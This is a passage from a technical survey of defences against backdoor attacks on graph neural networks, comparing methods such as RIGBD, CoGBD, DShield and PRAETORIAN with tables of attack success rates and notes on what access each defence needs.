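### Pruning edges and removing outliers

In their 2023 paper on unnoticeable attacks, Dai and colleagues noticed that GTA's trigger nodes look quite unlike the nodes they attach to, whereas neighbours in most real graphs resemble each other, a property called homophily. Their defence, Prune, compares the features at the two ends of every edge and removes the edge if the cosine similarity is low. The paper also presents an attack, UGBA, which gets past Prune by training the trigger generator to produce nodes that resemble the nodes they attach to.

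Zhang and Dai responded in 2024 with outlier removal. They train a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and then reconstructs it, and delete the nodes it reconstructs worst. UGBA's trigger nodes resemble their neighbours but are unusual in the graph as a whole, so this method finds them. Zhang and Dai's own attack, DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against an outlier detector until the triggers look ordinary.

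Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, ran both defences on Cora. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Edge pruning | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 98.98% | 17.63% | 0.04% |
| UGBA | 98.76% | 98.89% | 0.03% |
| DPGBA | 97.72% | 91.82% | 94.33% |

Each attack defeats the defences that came before it, which is what one would expect when the same papers propose both.

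Even deleting the right nodes may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues removed every trigger from Cora's training graph and trained a network on what was left. DPGBA's triggers still sent 34.72% of nodes to the target class, compared with 14.29% for a random guess among seven classes. The triggers resemble neighbours of the target class, so even a clean model responds to them. The success rates given below would therefore not fall to zero even if the training graph were cleaned perfectly.

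### Dropping edges at random

Zhang and colleagues also designed RIGBD, the edge-dropping defence that missed SPEAR's feature triggers. A trigger subgraph can influence its victim only through the edges that join them. Removing those edges should swing the prediction away from the target class, whereas removing one ordinary citation usually changes little.

The obvious procedure is to remove one edge at a time and watch the predictions. That takes too long on dense graphs, and it fails if two edges join the trigger to the node, because the remaining edge keeps the backdoor active. RIGBD instead removes each edge in the graph with a probability of one half, records every prediction, and repeats this 20 times. The score of node $v$ is

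$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_v,\; p_v^{(k)}\big),$$

where $p_v$ holds the class probabilities with all edges in place and $p_v^{(k)}$ holds those from round $k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a poisoned node has a 95% probability of the target class with the trigger and 10% without it. If we treat the other classes as one, each round that cuts off the trigger adds about 2.0 to the node's score. A clean node that slips from 95% to 90% adds only 0.017.

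A single edge to the trigger disappears in about ten of the 20 rounds. With two edges, both disappear in about five rounds, and with three, all three edges disappear in two or three rounds, so more edges weaken the signal but don't eliminate it.

During this check, the network uses only the features of each node's neighbours, not the node's own. Otherwise, removing edges would shift weight towards the node itself and change the predictions for clean nodes too. If a round removes all of a node's edges, RIGBD restores them, so the check gives little information about a node whose only neighbour is the trigger.

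Next, RIGBD ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class $t$. It goes down the list until it meets two nodes in a row with other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as the suspects, $S$. Finally, it trains a new classifier $f$ on the labelled nodes $L$ by minimising

$$\sum_{v \in S} \log f_t(v) \;+ \sum_{v \in L \setminus S} \ell\big(y_v, f(v)\big).$$

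The right-hand sum is the usual cross-entropy. The left-hand sum gets smaller as the classifier becomes less confident that the suspects belong to the target class, so the classifier learns to resist the trigger.

Much of RIGBD's protection comes from this training step. With only two rounds and 10% of edges removed, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. When those nodes were deleted and the network was trained normally, DPGBA still succeeded around 80% of the time. Training against them instead reduced this to 1.86%, presumably because the triggers RIGBD missed were similar to those it found. With the standard settings, no attack succeeded more than 0.34% of the time on any of six graphs, and accuracy on clean nodes stayed close to that of an undefended network.

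### RIGBD in other people's hands

Those results look much less reliable when other researchers run RIGBD. Pan and Chen tested it in their work on feature triggers. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang and colleagues) compared it with their own defences. The table shows how often the DPGBA attack still succeeded after RIGBD was applied in each paper.

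| Tested by | Poisoned nodes, Cora | Success, Cora | Poisoned nodes, PubMed | Success, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 0.01% | 160 | 0.03% |
| Pan and Chen | 40 | 12.40% | 160 | 1.61% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 12.30% | 40 | 11.80% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 75.48% | 40 | 95.88% |

RIGBD seems to do worse when the attacker poisons fewer nodes. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of nodes UGBA poisoned on Cora from 40 to ten and also changed a similarity threshold, the attack's success rate under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. But the number of poisoned nodes can't fully explain the results, since the last two rows of the table have the same numbers of poisoned nodes and very different success rates.

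Yang and colleagues also suggest that densely connected triggers keep enough edges to stay active during the random removal. That may be true on OGB-arxiv, where DPGBA learned to connect all three trigger nodes to the victim. On Cora, though, DPGBA used a single edge, and RIGBD still failed. Yang and colleagues say they tuned every rival method on validation data, so careless tuning is not an obvious explanation either. It is probably safest to treat RIGBD's near-zero figures as its best case.

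### Triggers without edges

Pan and Chen propose a defence called CoGBD to catch both subgraph triggers and feature triggers like SPEAR's. It measures how well a node's features fit those of its neighbours, since both kinds of trigger should disturb this fit. On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity between a node's features and its neighbours' combined features was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes that SPEAR had poisoned. On Flickr, it was 0.32 for clean nodes and 0.31 for poisoned ones.

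CoGBD therefore doesn't rely on similarity alone. It trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and its neighbourhood, and adds up three errors:

- the difference between the node's features and their reconstruction
- the difference between the neighbours' combined features and their reconstruction
- the difference between the node's own features and the reconstructed neighbourhood.

CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest totals as suspicious. It then cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the classifier against the labels of suspected poisoned nodes. To limit the harm from false alarms, it weights the suspected poisoned nodes based on their reconstruction errors.

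Under CoGBD, the SPEAR attack had a success rate of 7.27% on PubMed and zero on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Three subgraph attacks had success rates of at most 2.88%. CoGBD seems to need all three errors to defend against this range of attacks. When Pan and Chen left out the neighbourhood error, DPGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv rose from 0.06% to 78.46%, although SPEAR's stayed below 1%.

They also give a theorem that any effective attack lowers the average fit of poisoned nodes below that of clean ones. This difference helps, but it doesn't ensure that a detector can tell individual poisoned nodes from clean ones. In the same measurements, UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv had an average similarity of 0.80, almost the same as clean nodes.

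### Three anomaly scores

Zhao and colleagues combine simpler signals in their Multidimensional Anomaly Detection framework. They train a graph convolutional network on the poisoned graph to get an embedding, or internal representation, of every node, and another network to get class probabilities. Then they calculate three scores:

- the standard deviation of the values in a node's feature list, because trigger generators tend to produce unnatural values
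- the distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring nodes, which tends to be large if one of them is a trigger node
- the entropy of a node's class probabilities, which is low when the network is unusually sure of one class.

On Cora and PubMed, the framework removes the 3% of nodes or edges that look most suspicious on each score. On the larger graphs it removes 1%.

With Zhao and colleagues' framework, the attack success rate was at most 3.76% across four graphs and four attacks. One of the attacks was a clean-label version of UGBA, which poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, so every label in the graph is correct. Zhao and colleagues think RIGBD can't handle clean-label attacks, because it finds poisoned nodes through the mismatch between the trigger and the node's real class. Plain outlier removal did better than their framework against GTA and UGBA on Cora,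 and failed only against DPGBA.

These results depend on how the cut-offs are tuned. On Cora and Flickr, changing the entropy cut-off moved DPGBA's success rate between less than 1% and more than 80%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure that rate, and so can't tune the cut-off the way the experimenters could.

The other puzzle is that the framework, which only deletes things, reduced DPGBA's success rate on Cora to 0.53%, yet Zhang and colleagues found that DPGBA succeeded on 34.72% of nodes even when the training graph contained no triggers. The attacks may have differed in strength, or the framework may also have removed triggers from the test graph, which would be a fair defence but a different one from cleaning the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that edge pruning and outlier removal can work at either stage, but their experiments used those methods only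 during training, and they did much worse than the framework.

### Training with and without the labels

A poisoned node usually has the wrong label, which a model trained without labels can't learn. *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find poisoned nodes. It trains one network on the poisoned graph in the normal way and another without labels. The second network learns to recognise the same node in two slightly altered copies of the graph.

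The normal network learns from the poisoned nodes' labels, so it puts those nodes close to real members of the target class, while the label-free network leaves them far away. For each pair of nodes with the same label, DShield takes the distance in the label-free network, subtracts the distance in the normal one, and sets negative results to zero. If a poisoned paper and a real biology paper are 10 units apart without labels and 2 units apart with them, the result is 8. For two real biology papers with distances of 3 and 2, the result is 1.

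This doesn't help against clean-label attacks, where the labels are right. For those, DShield uses gradients to find the features that push each node towards its label. A backdoored model relies heavily on the features the attacker changed, so poisoned nodes have an unusual set of important features. DShield combines both kinds of distance and clusters the nodes in each class. It flags the nodes outside the main cluster as suspicious, on the assumption that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

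Every class has some unusual nodes, so DShield must still decide which class is the target. It trains another network and scores each class by how far its suspect nodes lie from the rest of the class. It then looks for a class whose score is unusually far from the median, measured in median absolute deviations. This is the same kind of outlier test that Neural Cleanse uses, and it has the same difficulty when there are few classes. PubMed has three, so the result again depends only on the two gaps between the median score and the others. If a clean graph's three scores were drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, a threshold of 2 would flag a class two thirds of the time.

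A false alarm does less harm in DShield than in Neural Cleanse, though. DShield trains the new classifier against the suspect nodes in the flagged class rather than rejecting a model or accusing a supplier. If those nodes were clean, accuracy may drop a little.

Yu and colleagues tested DShield with 21 attacks on seven datasets, four for node classification and three for whole-graph classification. On Cora, the UGBA attack succeeded on 97.51% of nodes without a defence, 54.47% with edge pruning and 1.33% with DShield. Edge pruning was the best of the six other defences in that test, but UGBA's designers built their attack to get past edge pruning, and the six didn't include RIGBD. The clean-label results are more impressive, with PerCBA's success rate falling from 84.87% to 3.41% on Cora and from 100% to 8.09% on PubMed.

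The two kinds of distance work against different attacks. Without one part of the label-free training, UGBA's success rate on Cora rose back to 63.84%, while a clean-label attack's rate stayed below 1%. Without the step that compresses the important features before comparing them, the clean-label attack's rate rose to 74.54%, while UGBA's stayed near zero.

DShield did poorly in a few cases. On OGB-arxiv, a version of Chen and colleagues' attack with one attached node still succeeded 35.72% of the time. This is less surprising because Chen and colleagues designed such nodes to fool models without backdoors. DShield also takes about 64 seconds on Cora, compared with one second for simple pruning, but the difference hardly matters for a check that runs once.

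### Correlation within a trigger and influence outside it

Yang and colleagues propose a defence, PRAETORIAN, with one score for triggers that rely on the combined effect of many nodes and another for triggers that rely on a few influential nodes.

The internal-correlation score measures how accurately a network can reconstruct a node's features from its surroundings. PRAETORIAN trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph with some nodes' features hidden. It then hides one node at a time and has the autoencoder reconstruct the features. The score is the reciprocal of the reconstruction error. Trigger nodes should score high, because the attacker has repeated a similar pattern many times and the autoencoder has memorised it.

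This is almost the reverse of outlier removal and CoGBD, which flag the nodes that are hardest to reconstruct. Both approaches can be right, because a trigger node may be quite unlike its neighbours and still be predictable from them if the same odd combination occurs in hundreds of places. Whether high or low reconstruction error points to a trigger therefore depends on the network's input and on what the network has had the chance to memorise.

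The external-influence score measures how much a node affects its neighbours. PRAETORIAN trains a normal classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features, and averages the change in its neighbours' predictions. Both scores are necessary, as the attack success rates on OGB-arxiv show:

| Attack | No defence | Correlation only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA (random fixed subgraphs) | 47.32% | 0.03% | 48.64% | 0.03% |
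| GTA | 93.68% | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 99.03% | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 92.26% | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |

The nodes in DPGBA's triggers are all connected to each other, so hiding one changes little. GTA often relies on a single trigger node, so there is no pattern inside the trigger to recognise.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the edges, so a suspicious trigger node also makes its victim look suspicious. It then checks whether the scores of the training nodes form two separate groups. If they do, it sets the cut-off at the largest gap near the top of the ranking and requires at least five suspects with the same label. If not, it reports nothing and keeps the normally trained model. The last step resembles RIGBD's, but PRAETORIAN trains against trigger nodes as well as poisoned ones.

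Across four graphs and four attacks, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%, with accuracy 0.62 percentage points lower than for models trained on clean graphs. The next best defence, which gives less weight to neighbours with dissimilar features, left an average success rate of 35.05%. When Yang and colleagues only deleted the nodes PRAETORIAN had found and retrained normally, the attacks still succeeded 66.07% of the time, even though it had found more than 90% of the poisoned nodes. Zhang and colleagues also saw with RIGBD that finding the poisoned nodes contributes less to the defence than what is done after finding them.

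All four of these attacks attach subgraphs. A feature trigger like SPEAR's might be harder for PRAETORIAN to find, because it is in the victim node's own features and adds no separate trigger node whose influence the method could measure. This is a guess based on how the scores work.

The papers behind CoGBD, DShield, PRAETORIAN and Zhao and colleagues' framework don't compare their methods with one another, so there is no good evidence for ranking them.

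### Attackers who know the defence

Edge pruning and outlier removal both failed once someone designed an attack to evade them. A new defence therefore needs testing against attackers who know how it works. Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ran such tests, but Zhao and colleagues did not.

One attack on DShield also trains the trigger generator to make poisoned nodes look normal to a label-free network. DShield cut the attack's success rate from 84.51% to 4.43% on Cora and from 88.72% to 32.61% on PubMed. Even a model trained on the PubMed graph without any triggers put 40.23% of the trigger-carrying nodes in the target class, so DShield had removed everything the backdoor added there. DShield also lowered accuracy, from 84.07% to 76.86% on Cora and from 85.22% to 79.17% on PubMed.

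The most successful attack against PRAETORIAN tried to weaken both scores at once by using one-node triggers and victims that already belonged to the target class. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them and the attack succeeded 18.09% of the time. But these restrictions also weakened the attack, which succeeded only 53.74% of the time without any defence. Poisoning more nodes made the attack stronger but easier to find. At 160 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found about 90% of them and the attack's success rate was zero.

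Another attack hid its triggers in noise. It could reach a success rate of 80% against PRAETORIAN only with so many poisoned nodes, or such large triggers, that accuracy on clean nodes dropped by at least ten percentage points. When an attacker had a full copy of the defence, PRAETORIAN still reduced the attack's success rate from 98.09% to zero. But the model's accuracy was low both before the defence (71.56%) and after it (68.07%), because the triggers had damaged the graph itself.

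These results are encouraging, but the defenders designed the tests. Given the history of edge pruning and outlier removal, attacks by people trying to break the defence should probably carry more weight.

### Repairing a finished model

Some methods start from a trained model and a little clean data, which is closer to what the buyer of a model has. One is GCleaner, from the 2024 paper *No Matter What You Do*, in which Zhang and colleagues recovered triggers from graph classifiers. It is the only defence in this section that reconstructs a trigger, and it uses that trigger to unlearn the backdoor.

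GCleaner fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean graphs, then uses this copy as the teacher and the original as the student. The student receives clean graphs and graphs with the recovered trigger, and learns to respond as the teacher does. It also learns to match the teacher on which parts of a graph matter most, which is meant to preserve useful knowledge while removing the backdoor. Using 1% of the clean data, Zhang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 10% with almost no loss of accuracy.

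*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) also uses a fine-tuned copy as a teacher, but it doesn't look for a trigger. It trains the suspect model to match the teacher's internal representations and the relations between layers, and reports attack success rates below 5% with 3% of the clean data. The repair doesn't depend on a universal trigger existing, which is an advantage on graphs, but the user doesn't learn what the backdoor was or whether there was one.

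Both papers deal with classifiers of whole graphs. For a node classifier, a clean sample would have to include the nodes' neighborhoods, and a repaired model might behave differently in another part of the graph.

### What each defence needs

The table compares the defences by the access they require. "Control of training" means that the defender trains the final model, and the last column shows whether the method lets the defender conclude that there is no backdoor. The entry for Neural Cleanse refers to the version for nodes described earlier.

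| Method | Poisoned training graph | Clean data | Control of training | Starts from a finished model | Recovers a trigger | Can report no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outlier removal | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| RIGBD | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CoGBD | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multidimensional Anomaly Detection | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
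| DShield | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PRAETORIAN | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GCleaner (whole graphs) | No | About 1% | Retrains the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (whole graphs) | No | About 3% | Retrains the model | Yes | No | No |
| Neural Cleanse for nodes | No | Clean nodes and their graph | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column separates detection from cleaning. RIGBD always picks a target class, because some node always has the highest score. CoGBD and Zhao and colleagues' framework always flag a fixed share of the nodes, even on a clean graph. These outputs do little harm if the aim is a safe model, but they don't show whether an attack took place. PRAETORIAN can abstain, and DShield can find that no class stands out. But the main results for both come from poisoned graphs, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

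None of the methods in the table works with the model alone. MM-BD, the margin test for images, comes close, but it searches over all possible inputs, which for a node include the surrounding graph.

Someone inspecting a downloaded node classifier therefore can't use the defences with the best results unless the supplier also sends the training graph. The inspector could then run PRAETORIAN or DShield on the graph, which might well reveal the attack if an honest supplier had collected poisoned data without noticing. But a dishonest supplier could send a clean copy of the graph, which would not show what the model had learned from. Training a new model on that copy would be safer than trusting the download, but then there would have been little point in downloading the model.

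The repair methods have the right starting point, and a cautious user could apply one without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. But they still need to be adapted to node classifiers, and they don't solve the detection problem.

Some of these signals might also work once the model is in use. When a new account joins a social network, for example, the operator could hide each of its neighbours in turn and check whether the prediction depends on just one of them. This needs only the downloaded model and the operator's own graph, and it would work even if every node needed a different trigger. Like the node-by-node search described earlier, it would have to allow for how well connected each node is. The papers discussed here use these signals to clean training graphs and don't test them on models already in use.
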